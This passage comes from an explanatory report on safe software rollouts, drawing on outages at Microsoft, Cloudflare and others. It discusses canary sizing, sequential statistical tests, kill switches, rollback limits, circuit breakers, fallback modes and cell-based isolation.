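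Several other repairs deal with what happens when the checks fail. Cleanup work must now go through the same stages as any other change. Engineers can return to any earlier known good version with one click, so one bad save no longer breaks the rollback. If a master process crashes, its workers *fail stale*, meaning they keep serving traffic with the settings they already have, which for most websites is much better than going offline.

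Microsoft also designed a process called the Food Taster, which acts as a canary on every server but handles no customer traffic. It loads each new configuration first and does all the risky work at once. The master process loads the same configuration, and then instructs the workers to do so, only if the Food Taster reports "Config OK". If the configuration crashes the Food Taster, the other processes never load it.

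This should stop faults that appear while a server processes its settings, including those behind both October outages. It is less useful against faults that only a real request triggers. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, loaded normally and crashed Windows only when the next pipe event occurred. A file like that would have passed a check in a process that handles no traffic.

Microsoft gave dates for the unfinished work. The only later status report comes from a Microsoft support forum thread, *How do I get an updated status on YKYN-BWZ incident* (Gee, 2026), in which a moderator answered a customer's question on 13 March.

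| Repair | Plan in December 2025 | Moderator's answer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Food Taster on every server | January 2026 | Completed in January |
| Faster rollouts again | After the Food Taster | Completed; under 20 minutes |
| Tests across control-plane versions | February 2026 | Completed in February |
| Server recovery in under 10 minutes | March 2026 | 12 to 15 minutes; final work in testing |
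| Separating customers so that one cannot harm another | June 2026 | In progress |

The answer comes from a moderator who was not one of the engineers and relied on public updates, so it is weak evidence. The moderator wrote only that the incident number "appears to reference" a Front Door outage. Microsoft plausibly finished the January and February items, but it is unclear whether it completed the separation of customers planned for June.

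Microsoft runs a second, independent Front Door fleet for its own critical services, and the first services it moved there use a configuration that is a day old. This would protect them from any bad setting that causes a crash within a day, but it also makes changes slower.

### Load that a small test cannot reproduce

Some changes are harmless on one machine but cause an outage when many machines make them at the same time. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two examples from September 2026.

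On 29 September, a planned deployment in the Sweden Central region emptied a service's caches, its stores of recently used data, at a busy time of day. The service then had to request the data again, and defects in how it read the caches made this worse, so traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level. Automatic checks treated that system's servers as healthy only if they could connect to a database. When the network ran out of connections, the checks began restarting servers, which left fewer to do the work. Customers of Azure's AI services in the region had errors and delays for almost six hours. A canary of a few servers would have emptied only a few caches and might have looked fine. Deploying in one region at a time probably limited the damage, since the surge stayed in Sweden Central.

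The next day's outage involved *gateways*, which connect customers' networks to Azure. Microsoft had paused operating-system updates for a group of them. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short period instead of gradually, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from shared regional services. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, and the services could not keep up.

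Azure updates redundant gateways one after another so that one can carry the traffic while the other restarts. But its health check tested whether a restarted gateway was running, so it marked the gateway as healthy before the gateway had recovered its routes. The update then moved to the partner, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded the last known good configurations stored locally, and connections returned. Those copies were intact, unlike the Front Door snapshot the year before.

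### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

Six weeks later, a much larger outage hit Microsoft 365, which includes email, documents and online meetings. Microsoft had rolled out the defect months earlier through its normal staged process, and ordinary working conditions triggered it that day.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, attributes the disruption to a latent Windows defect in the network gateway servers that the email service Exchange Online uses. Three conditions together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

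The preliminary report of 15 November traced the defect to a fix that Microsoft had released in July specifically for these servers, according to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix passed the company's safe deployment process and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under heavy load it caused *lock contention*, in which tasks have to wait because a lock lets only one at a time use a shared resource. The contention used up the servers' processing power and memory until they stopped responding.

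Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but its laboratories tended to use weaker computers with fewer processor cores. The contention gets worse with more cores because more tasks compete for the lock, so the weaker hardware made the test easier to pass. The mix of traffic in the tests also differed from real traffic.

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automatic failover moved Teams onto the gateway that Exchange uses. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was already out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. Load rose through the day, and a few servers failed in some regions, but automatic repairs dealt with them. Microsoft's monitoring detected connection problems at 16:03, and the outage officially began at 16:20.

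From then on, the system's normal response to a failed server made things worse. It sent the server's traffic to healthy ones, which carried the same defect and now had more work. If a share *f* of identical servers fails and the rest take over all the traffic, each survivor's load grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*):

| Share of servers lost | Load on each remaining server |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.01 times normal |
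| 14% | 1.16 times normal |
| 50% | 2 times normal |
| 80% | 5 times normal |

The table does not account for the extra Teams traffic or for lost requests. In reality, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and the failure took less than two hours to spread across the fleet. Microsoft divides its servers into units with barriers between them to contain this kind of cascade, but a separate fault stopped the barriers from working.

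The cause was hard to identify during the outage. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's public statements. In an early one, Microsoft said that increased traffic was not to blame and that servers were failing automated health checks. Those failures were a symptom of the overload. At 19:00 Microsoft paused all deployments and configuration changes, which was a sensible precaution but could not undo a change from July. Twenty minutes later, engineers worked out that the extra load was the failed servers' share of the traffic.

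The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's measure, although Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* having email again after nearly 18 hours. Most Exchange users could not open their mailboxes. Teams and several other services could move off the gateway, but Exchange was too large. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), all delayed business email eventually arrived, but some messages to inactive consumer accounts expired and bounced.

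Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they restarted, and partly because the change was too old to undo quickly. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, who wrote that rollback and feature flags could not quickly revert a bug "from several months previous". Engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier behaviour, then take groups of servers out of service to install it. Front Door had overwritten its safe version within minutes, while the safe version of Microsoft 365 was months out of date when engineers needed it.

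### Why July's rollout could not show the defect

A canary group in July would have carried about as much traffic per server as the rest of the fleet, which was too little to trigger the defect. Comparing updated servers with unchanged ones would therefore have shown no difference. Waiting an extra day or week at each stage would not have revealed the defect unless a similar combination of failover, maintenance and peak traffic had occurred in that time.

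Even if a few updated servers had failed, the damage would have been small. With 1% of servers down, the others would have had about 1% more work, and they were still running the old code. During a staged rollout, servers that have not yet received the change can take over work from failed ones without sharing the change's defects. Fewer of these servers remain after each stage, and none remain when the rollout finishes. Only then could the extra load from one failed server trigger the same fault in the next, across the whole fleet.

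A finished rollout is good evidence that a change works under the conditions that occurred during the rollout, but it provides little evidence about rarer conditions. Operators can look for hidden weaknesses by running load tests on the hardware they use in production and by practising failovers at busy times, though these tests will still miss combinations of conditions that nobody thought to try.

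Old defects also complicate the investigation, because engineers usually start with the most recent changes. buckleyPLANET points out that a review of the previous 7 or 14 days would have missed the July fix, and recommends looking back at least 90 days, although exactly 90 would have been slightly too short in this case.

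## How large and how slow should a test rollout be?

Operators have to choose how many machines to put in a canary and how long to watch them. A larger canary exposes more machines to a faulty update, and watching the canary longer delays the rollout even when the update works.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose each machine that receives a faulty update has a probability *p* of failing during the bake time. It escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If machines fail independently, all *n* machines in the canary escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

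**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the canary needs about **3/p** machines.

| Chance that an updated machine fails | Machines needed for 95% detection | Estimate from 3/p |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
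| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

If 300 independent machines run an update without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a fleet of a million, a rate just under 1% would still harm nearly 10,000 machines.

Independence between servers is a strong assumption. Three hundred servers with the same hardware, settings and workload may all pass or all fail, and would then provide little more evidence than one server.

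The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the first failure. That is realistic when machines almost never crash, but less so when failures are common. Suppose 1% of machines normally fail during the bake time and the update raises this to 1.1%. The 3/*p* rule gives 3,000 machines, but about 30 of those would fail anyway, and three more would not stand out. A standard comparison with an equally large unchanged group would need more than 200,000 machines in each group to detect the increase 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. Comparing a language model's success rates before and after an update is difficult for the same reason.

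Operators can make a failure easier to see by measuring the canary separately from the rest of the service. In Google's example, the faulty canary raises the error rate of the whole service to only 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends comparing the canary with a new copy of the old version, started at the same time and given the same amount of traffic. Otherwise, the effects of a recent restart could be confused with those of the update.

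### Faults that affect only some machines

If a fault can harm only a share *s* of the fleet, a randomly chosen machine fails with probability *s* × *p*, and a random canary needs about **3/(s × p)** machines. Suppose an update crashes every computer with one language edition of Windows, and 0.1% of the fleet uses that edition. Then *s* is 0.001 and *p* is 1, so the operator needs about 3,000 random machines, or just one that has that edition. A random canary of 100 would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

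A *stratified canary* includes machines from every important group. One machine per group is enough if the fault is certain to appear there. If it is less certain, the canary needs about 3/*p* machines from each group. Deciding which differences matter is difficult. Five Windows versions, ten languages, four product versions and one on-or-off setting make 400 combinations. Three more on-or-off settings would make 3,200, and testing one machine from each would take more machines than the random canary needed.

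Crameri, Knežević and colleagues (2007), in *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System*, proposed finding the groups automatically. Their research system, Mirage, works in three steps:

1. It records the libraries, settings files and other resources that a program uses on each machine.
2. It lists how these differ from the resources on the vendor's own reference machine.
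3. It puts machines with the same or similar differences into a cluster. One representative of each cluster then tests an update before the others receive it.

The researchers tested Mirage on 21 Linux set-ups running the MySQL database, some of which had one of two known upgrade problems. With software to interpret all the relevant settings files, Mirage produced clusters that each contained only machines that would behave the same way after the upgrade. It made 12 more clusters than this upgrade required, which would slow a rollout but not hide a fault. Without the MySQL-specific software, it misplaced two machines. Automatic grouping therefore still depends on the vendor knowing which of its product's settings matter.

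Crameri and colleagues also simulated an upgrade to a fleet of 100,000 machines in 20 equal clusters, with three faults that together could affect a quarter of the fleet. When every machine received the upgrade at once, the faults affected about 25,000 machines. Upgrading one cluster at a time, starting with each cluster's representatives, reduced this to three machines, one for each fault. This is a best case, because the simulation assumed that representatives were always online and that their tests recognised every fault.

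The slower method needs two rounds of downloading and testing per cluster, one for the representative and one for the remaining machines, so 20 clusters take 40 rounds even if nothing fails. At half an hour per round, that is 20 hours. A vendor could instead test all the representatives at once and then release to all the other machines, which would take an hour. But a fault that the representatives missed would then reach the rest of the fleet at once.

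Few administrators could run a representative test themselves. Crameri and colleagues surveyed 50 administrators, whose average estimate was that 8.6% of upgrades caused problems. Half had a test environment, but only four configured it identically to their working machines. The administrators volunteered through mailing lists and a forum, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### What canaries needed in real outages

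The table ranks four earlier cases from the easiest to catch to the hardest.

| Fault | Smallest useful canary | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024: near-certain crash | One Windows machine with an affected sensor | Until the next named-pipe event, probably minutes |
| McAfee, April 2010: crash on one Windows version | One PC with Windows XP Service Pack 3 and the relevant scanner setting | Until the scanner checked running programs |
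| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025: delayed crash | One server that received the bad metadata | Until the later cleanup ran |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026: failure under heavy load | No small group would have been enough | More than three months passed before the conditions occurred |

Catching the first two faults required a suitable test machine, the third a long enough wait, and the fourth a realistic load test. None required a canary of thousands of machines. Large random canaries are more useful for catching faults that affect a small proportion of otherwise similar machines. Such faults rarely cause famous outages, so this list probably understates how common they are.

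### How long to wait

If an operator waits an hour at each stage and needs ten minutes to detect a problem, the canary catches only harm that appears in the first 50 minutes. Adding machines can sometimes replace a longer wait. Suppose a fault strikes at random, on average once every 10,000 machine-hours. By the rule of three, the canary needs 30,000 machine-hours for about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which could mean 1,000 machines for 30 hours or 30,000 machines for one hour. But if a memory leak takes 30 hours to crash each machine, the operator must wait 30 hours however many machines are in the canary.

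Google advises choosing a length for the test rollout, or canary, that fits the work. It also recommends running one canary at a time, so a company that releases daily can't test each version for a week. A canary run when traffic is low may miss performance faults. For slow jobs such as video encoding, the test should last at least as long as one job. The period each metric covers must also fit the canary's length, because an hourly error count for a 30-minute canary would include errors from before it began. Google suggests first checking a small group for clear signals such as crashes, then using a larger group to check less obvious metrics.

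Microsoft's Gandalf system monitors Azure rollouts and stops suspicious ones, using two observation periods. Li, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Gandalf* (2020) that most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of an update. A fast analysis therefore compares the hour before each update with the hour after it, and can produce a decision in about five minutes. A slower analysis covers 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

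The longer period caught a faulty network update that crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation. The update's installation script had missed one hardware revision, leaving those machines with old firmware and a new driver. A canary could reveal this fault only if it included that revision and ran for at least a day.

Waiting also makes it harder to identify the faulty update. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received several updates daily. Gandalf gives more weight to an update that came shortly before the failures, and checks whether they occurred on the machines that had received it. It also discounts faults that were occurring before the update.

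During 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the servers that run customers' virtual machines. About 92% of its alarms for these updates were correct, and no bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage. In 99.2% of the cases where Gandalf decided to stop a rollout, it did so before the update reached production. These results are strong evidence for watching releases closely, but they would not include a latent defect that nothing had yet triggered.

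Over more than 1,200 regional releases of Azure's management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report its *recall*, the share of real faults caught, as 99.8%, but catching 37 faults and missing two gives about 95% by the usual definition. The higher figure may be the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a fault.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This figure is much lower than Gandalf's percentages, partly because Waze counts every incident, including those that no release caused.

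### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Operators want to stop a bad rollout as soon as possible, so they check its metrics repeatedly. But a standard statistical test set to a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if they run it once. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The risk still rises, but more slowly, when each check includes the data from earlier ones.

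Checking a test rollout repeatedly with a standard statistical test can raise false alarms. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A *sequential test*, which limits the total risk of a false alarm across all checks, raised none.

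The sequential test achieves this by allowing a wider margin of error around the measured distribution. For *n* observations and a permitted false-alarm probability α, the margins are:

- **One check:** √[ln(2/α) / 2n]
- **Any number of checks:** 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

With α at 5% and 1,000 observations, the first margin is 4.3 percentage points and the second is 8.7. The sequential test needs a larger difference at any moment, but the rollout can be stopped as soon as the test finds one. At Netflix, it detected an increase in video start-up delays after about 65 seconds and a fall in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues wrote that the company's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. These were two chosen cases at a company with heavy traffic, and a service with less traffic would need longer to collect enough data.

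Operators can shorten a test rollout by adjusting for known differences between devices. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) showed that this adjustment reduced the time needed for a streaming company's canary test.

Sequential tests still depend on assumptions about the data. At Uber, one user could generate many related observations, and treating them as independent produced too many false alarms. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) kept the false alarm rate below 5% over a week of hourly checks by estimating the variation between groups of users. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which one type of sequential detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. Operators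 should therefore try a detector on data from periods without a faulty update before letting it stop releases.

The best statistical test also depends on how often the operator checks the results. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compared a test designed for a fixed schedule with one that allows checks at any time. With five planned checks, the fixed-schedule test detected a real effect 87% of the time, against 69% for the flexible test. With 200 checks, the fixed-schedule test detected it 10% of the time and the flexible test 75%. A company that examines a canary only at the end of each stage may therefore do better with the fixed-schedule test.

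False alarms can also come from poorly designed checks. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced the false-positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. Its engineers improved the default checks and let service owners try new thresholds on 30 days of past data. Owners can also skip a check on the smallest canary groups, which produce too little data for a reliable result.

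### When an urgent update should move faster

A longer rollout is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the delay. Let *q* be the chance that an update is seriously faulty, *H* the harm if it reaches the whole fleet, and *r* the share of that harm that testing prevents. If a delay of *T* hours costs *C* per hour, the expected loss is:

**q × H × (1 − r) + C × T**

Suppose one update in 500 is seriously faulty, roughly McAfee's rate between 2006 and 2012, and each faulty update would do $100 million of harm. Suppose also that a five-minute canary prevents 70% of that harm and a two-hour staged rollout prevents 90%, and that delay costs $10,000 an hour for a routine update and $1 million an hour for protection against a fast-spreading attack. The dollar amounts and prevention rates are illustrative.

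| Release method | Expected loss, routine update | Expected loss, urgent update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone at once | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Five-minute canary, then everyone | about $61,000 | about $143,000 |
| Two-hour staged rollout | $40,000 | $2,020,000 |

The routine update should go through the two-hour rollout. The urgent one should move much faster, but the five-minute canary is still worthwhile. Skipping it would make sense only if each hour of delay cost more than about $1.7 million. An update written in a hurry may also be more likely to contain a fault, which strengthens the case for a quick test.

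Crameri and colleagues would let a vendor send an urgent upgrade to everyone at once if the vendor was highly confident in it. That confidence is unreliable, since CrowdStrike's and McAfee's faulty files had both passed the companies' own checks.

Companies can decide before an emergency how much risk to accept. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a central review board that sets the expected loss the organisation will accept in exchange for faster releases. Zhao and colleagues describe a rollout whose pace depends on the evidence so far and the company's risk tolerance, so a release with good early results can move ahead sooner.

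In early 2018, Microsoft had to protect millions of Azure machines against Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Li and colleagues report that engineers made Gandalf, the monitoring system, extremely sensitive for this rollout and accepted more false alarms because they had enough staff to investigate every one.

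## How can the damage be limited once a bad update is out?

Some faulty updates will get past any canary, and urgent updates may go out after only a few minutes of testing. Operators then have to stop the fault from spreading, keep the service running and repair what has already broken. They have several controls for this, but each depends on something the fault may have disabled.

| Control | What it does | What it needs |
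|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Turns off one feature or update | Machines that can still receive the command, and a tested "off" state |
| Rollback | Returns machines to the last known good version | An intact copy of that version, and no destroyed data |
| Automatic stop | Halts changes that come too fast or too broadly | A limit set in advance and checked before each change |
| Fallback mode | Determines what a machine does when its input is bad or missing | Code that can recognise the bad input without crashing |
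| Cells | Confine a fault to one part of the fleet | Updates that go to one cell at a time |

### Kill switches

A kill switch helps only machines that can receive its command. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file within 78 minutes, but no command could reach a computer that crashed before it connected to the network. For faults like this, the machine should check the switch before it loads new content, or disable the content automatically after several failed starts.

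The command also needs a fast delivery route. Google recommends using the normal release system for this rather than a separate emergency channel. The system should be able to run as fast as anyone might ever need, with adjustable limits that normally slow it down and that engineers can raise in an emergency. Because engineers use the system every day, they already know that it works. But a fault in it would block both normal and emergency releases, so they still need another way to reach the machines.

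Turning something off can also do harm, as it did in December 2025 when Cloudflare used a kill switch on a type of rule it had never tried it on. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a similar mistake during a 2016 YouTube outage, when engineers tried to reduce load with a risky procedure and caused a cascading failure. Google concluded that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the outage. A risky remedy can do little more harm if everything is already down, but it could make things much worse if 5% of requests are failing.

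Walcer and colleagues advise engineers to identify their "big red button" before they submit a risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged the desktop computer that was sending out the change.

### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback also needs practice. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an exercise in which engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Many services depended on it, and within minutes staff and customers could not reach important systems. The engineers tried to reverse the change, but nobody had tested the reversal and it failed. They restored access within an hour using another method that they had tested.

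A successful rollback changes only the version a machine runs. It does not restore files that the bad version deleted, as McAfee's and Microsoft Defender's customers discovered. In February 2017, a failure of Google's login tokens caused 32,000 home Wi-Fi devices to reset to factory settings, according to Walcer and colleagues. Repairing the token service could not restore the owners' settings.

Google's automation once erased the disks of a whole class of servers. It had received two requests to shut down the same small server site. On the second, its query for the machines in the rack returned an empty result, which it then used as a filter on the machine database. An empty filter matched every machine at every small site in the world. Within an hour, engineers had moved all traffic to the large sites, which Google managed differently and which had enough spare capacity. Rebuilding was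 slower because the installation system could not set up thousands of machines at once. Most of the lost capacity was back within three days, but the last machines took a month or two.

Rolling back can also reopen a security hole. Google handles this with a minimum version number, which it raises one release after the fix. Suppose version 5 fixes a hole in version 4. Machines can still return to version 4 at first, in case the fix is faulty. Once version 5 has proved stable, version 6 raises the minimum to 5, and any machine that has run version 6 can no longer install version 4. If engineers find a bad version in the meantime, they can add it to a *deny list*, which stops machines from installing it again.

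### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

An automated cleanup job at Cloudflare deleted settings that customers were still using. Some customers have their own blocks of internet addresses, called *prefixes*, and Cloudflare announces these to other networks so that traffic for them comes to its servers. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, visitors' connections look for another route until they time out. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain what went wrong:

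1. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, which staff did by hand. The new job was meant to find prefixes marked for deletion and remove them automatically.
2. The job requested this list using a parameter called "pending_delete", but left its value empty.
3. The server returned the list of pending deletions only if the parameter had a value. Without one, it returned every customer prefix.
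4. The job treated everything on the list as due for deletion. It began removing prefixes along with their *service bindings*, the settings that connect a prefix to a Cloudflare product.

The job started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare's staff became involved at 18:13, after failures on the website of its public DNS service, and an engineer stopped the job at 18:46. By then, the job had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes (25%) that customers had brought to Cloudflare.

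The damage was limited because the job withdrew prefixes one at a time. At its average pace of 22 a minute, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. A single bulk command could have withdrawn every prefix before anyone noticed.

But stopping the job partway left customers in different states, and each state needed its own repair. Most had lost only the announcement, and from 19:19 Cloudflare told them they could turn it back on from its dashboard. Others had also lost some of their bindings, so they could restore only some prefixes. Customers who had lost all their bindings could restore nothing from the dashboard. Cloudflare had restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:30. For the remaining 300 or so, it had to send the missing settings to every machine in its network, which it finished at 23:03. The repair took several times as long as the deletion, whether the total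 duration was 6 hours 7 minutes, as Tuber and Trumic state, or 5 hours 7 minutes, as their own timeline shows.

Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a job that made changes without a customer's request. Its test data was also not realistic enough to reveal the error.

The job was part of Code Orange, the resilience programme Cloudflare began after its two outages in late 2025. The programme aimed to replace risky manual work with automated changes that roll out gradually. However, changes to the address database still took effect across the whole network immediately, because the gradual rollout for that system was unfinished. Cloudflare also automated the task before it had a replacement for two protections that manual work provided. A person removing prefixes by hand would have worked slowly and would probably have noticed that the list included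 every customer.

After the incident, Cloudflare planned to take snapshots of the address settings and release each one in stages, so that engineers could quickly return any customer to an earlier snapshot. Such snapshots would have removed most of the work of sorting out the mixed states. During an outage, customers would be unable to change their settings, but their traffic would keep flowing. Cloudflare also planned a *circuit breaker*, an automatic stop that trips when too many prefixes disappear or when they disappear too quickly.

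### Automatic stops

In February, a circuit breaker that limited withdrawals to 1% of customer prefixes per hour would have stopped the job after 43 withdrawals, about two minutes after it began.

Google has used such limits since 2009. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe a central service that Google's automation must ask for permission before it acts on a machine. The service can apply five kinds of rule:

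- **Rate:** at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers may go out of service for good in any hour.
- **Number at once:** at most 5% of the machines that deliver web content from a data centre may be restarting at the same time.
- **Condition:** a machine may restart only if it is not running any customers' virtual machines.
- **Health:** nothing may disrupt Google's web search if its on-call engineer has recently received an alert.
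- **Braking:** upgrades to network switches must stop if recent upgrades have broken switches.

Perot and Schulman say the service has prevented many outages, though they give no figures. Its main advantage is that it can stop mistakes nobody foresaw. In one of their examples, the data used by a script for retiring old switches changed, and the script began to match every load balancer of one type. The disk-erasing bug had a different cause, but the same rate limit would have contained both.

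Any limit on a rollout has to be checked before the update is sent, because monitoring is too slow to contain a fast push. The limit also has to apply to the right quantity, such as the number of machines that can receive new content per hour. That limit would have contained CrowdStrike's July 2024 release, but a limit on the number of changes would have let it through because the release was a single small file.

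Some large changes are legitimate, so engineers need a way to override the limits. Google's overrides expire automatically so that temporary exceptions don't become permanent. Google also suggests giving automation a *change budget*. Once the automation has used it up, a person must decide whether to allow more. The permission service can also have a bad configuration, so Google divides it into parts, updates it slowly and has a switch to turn it off.

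A machine can also protect itself by rejecting an update that would cut it off. Google describes this safeguard for lists of revoked credentials, which servers use to determine which machines they should no longer trust. A faulty or malicious list could revoke every machine in the company, but each server can refuse any list that revokes its own credentials. A list that revokes every machine then has no effect. If a list revokes 70% of machines, those 70% ignore it and keep accepting one another. The worst case is a list that revokes half, which still leaves half the machines working together.

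A simpler safeguard could also have prevented Google's disk erasures and Cloudflare's prefix deletions. In both cases, a program treated an empty value as "all". A command that deletes things should reject an empty filter and delete everything only when the caller explicitly requests it.

### Fail stale, fail open or fail closed

When a program receives data that it cannot use, it can *fail stale* and keep using the old version, *fail open* and skip the check that depends on the data, or *fail closed* and refuse all requests. In Google's example, if the list of who may use a system does not load, a program that fails open lets everybody in, and one that fails closed lets nobody in.

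When an update is faulty, Cloudflare's software now tries the old version first. If no usable old version exists, the software fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service would be better than none. If the oversized bot management file of November 2025 arrived again, the proxy would reject it and keep the previous one.

The right choice depends on which mistake would cost more:

| Component | Reasonable fallback | Reason |
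|---|---|---|
| Bot filter on a public website | Stale, then open | Admitting some bots is better than shutting out every visitor |
| Login or permission check | Closed | Failing open would admit anyone |
| List of revoked credentials | Stale | An old list still blocks the credentials revoked before it |
| Usage quota | Stale, then open | A short period of overuse usually does little harm |
| Job that deletes data | Closed | Staff can delete an item later but may be unable to restore it |

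Whether a security filter should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. Failing open is probably right for a shop's public pages, but a filter that is the only barrier in front of medical or financial records should fail closed. The company that owns the website knows what the filter protects better than the vendor does, so ideally the company would make the choice.

Login pages often combine several checks. The one that failed on Cloudflare's login page in November 2025 was Turnstile, which tests whether a visitor is human. Turnstile could arguably have failed open, letting visitors through untested, for a short time, because they would still have faced the password check, which has to fail closed.

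Failing open also requires a sensible default value, unlike the bot score of zero that Cloudflare's older proxy gave every visitor that day.

An attacker can exploit a program that fails open. Google gives the example of a server that checks credentials against a central database and accepts them if part of that system is unreachable. Someone with a revoked credential could flood the network links to that system and then log in. Google therefore prefers to store a copy of the revocation list on each server, so that it fails stale.

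Failing stale works only if the program recognises that the new data is bad, and CrowdStrike's file loaded normally before it caused a crash. A machine that rejects every update without raising an alert can also look healthy while its protection becomes outdated. The Coder Cafe, a software newsletter, similarly says that a system that fails open should not hide the underlying problem. Operators need an alert whenever machines start using a fallback.

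### Cells and shuffle sharding

A *cell* is a complete, independent copy of a service that handles a fixed share of customers and keeps its own data. A thin routing layer sends each customer's requests to the right cell. In an example from AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), a service with ten cells loses one, and 90% of requests are unaffected.

Cells have a fixed maximum size, so engineers can test one under the heaviest load it will ever carry, which is usually too expensive to do for a whole large service. Such a test can reveal faults that appear only under heavy load, like the one in Microsoft 365's gateway servers. A company does not necessarily need more servers, because it can divide the ones it has. But it has to run many copies of the service and monitor each one separately, and all of them depend on the router.

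*Shuffle sharding* assigns each customer a group of servers that can partly overlap with other customers' groups. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a service with eight servers, where one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. If all eight servers share the work, the request can crash each in turn. If the servers are split into four fixed pairs, the request crashes one pair and cuts off the quarter of customers assigned to it.

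Eight servers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If AWS spreads customers evenly over all 28, only 3.6% of them have the same pair as the troublesome customer. Another 12 pairs share one server with that customer's pair. Customers on those 12 stay online if their software retries failed requests on the other server. The remaining 15 pairs share no server with the troublesome customer's pair and are unaffected.

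The number of possible server combinations grows quickly with the number of servers. AWS's DNS service, Route 53, has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

This protects customers from one another's bad requests, but not from an update sent to every server. Lavhate makes the same point about cells in *Cell-Based Architecture on AWS, Part 4* (2026). The table shows the share of customers who lose both their servers as a crashing update spreads through all eight, assuming the update reaches the fixed pairs one pair at a time.

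| Servers with the bad update | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding, 28 pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% |
| 6 | 75% | 54% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Shuffle sharding is much better early in a rollout but doesn't help at the end. The middle rows may also understate the damage, because the surviving servers might not be able to handle all the traffic. Dividing a fleet therefore makes a staged rollout safer but does not replace it.

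Identical cells also share any latent defect in their code, so a trigger that reaches all of them will crash them all. In March 2020, a change in traffic patterns activated a hidden bug in a device that Google used throughout its network. Walcer and colleagues report that the outage was only partial because Google had several backbone networks and could move important traffic to one that still worked. Using different equipment for the same task costs more, but it is one of the few protections against a defect that has already reached every machine.

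Cloudflare has begun dividing its services by type of customer. Workers, its system for running customers' programs, now consists of several independent services, one of which handles only free customers. Cloudflare sends new versions to free customers first. It updates the least critical groups quickly and often, and the most critical ones more slowly. In one week of April 2026 it started more than 50 releases this way, and new releases often began before earlier ones had finished. According to Cloudflare, a change that broke Workers would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system rolled it back. That is plausible for immediate crashes, but free customers are a poor test of features that only paying customers use. In May 2026, Cloudflare was still working to extend the method to many of its other systems.

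### Reaching the controls during an outage

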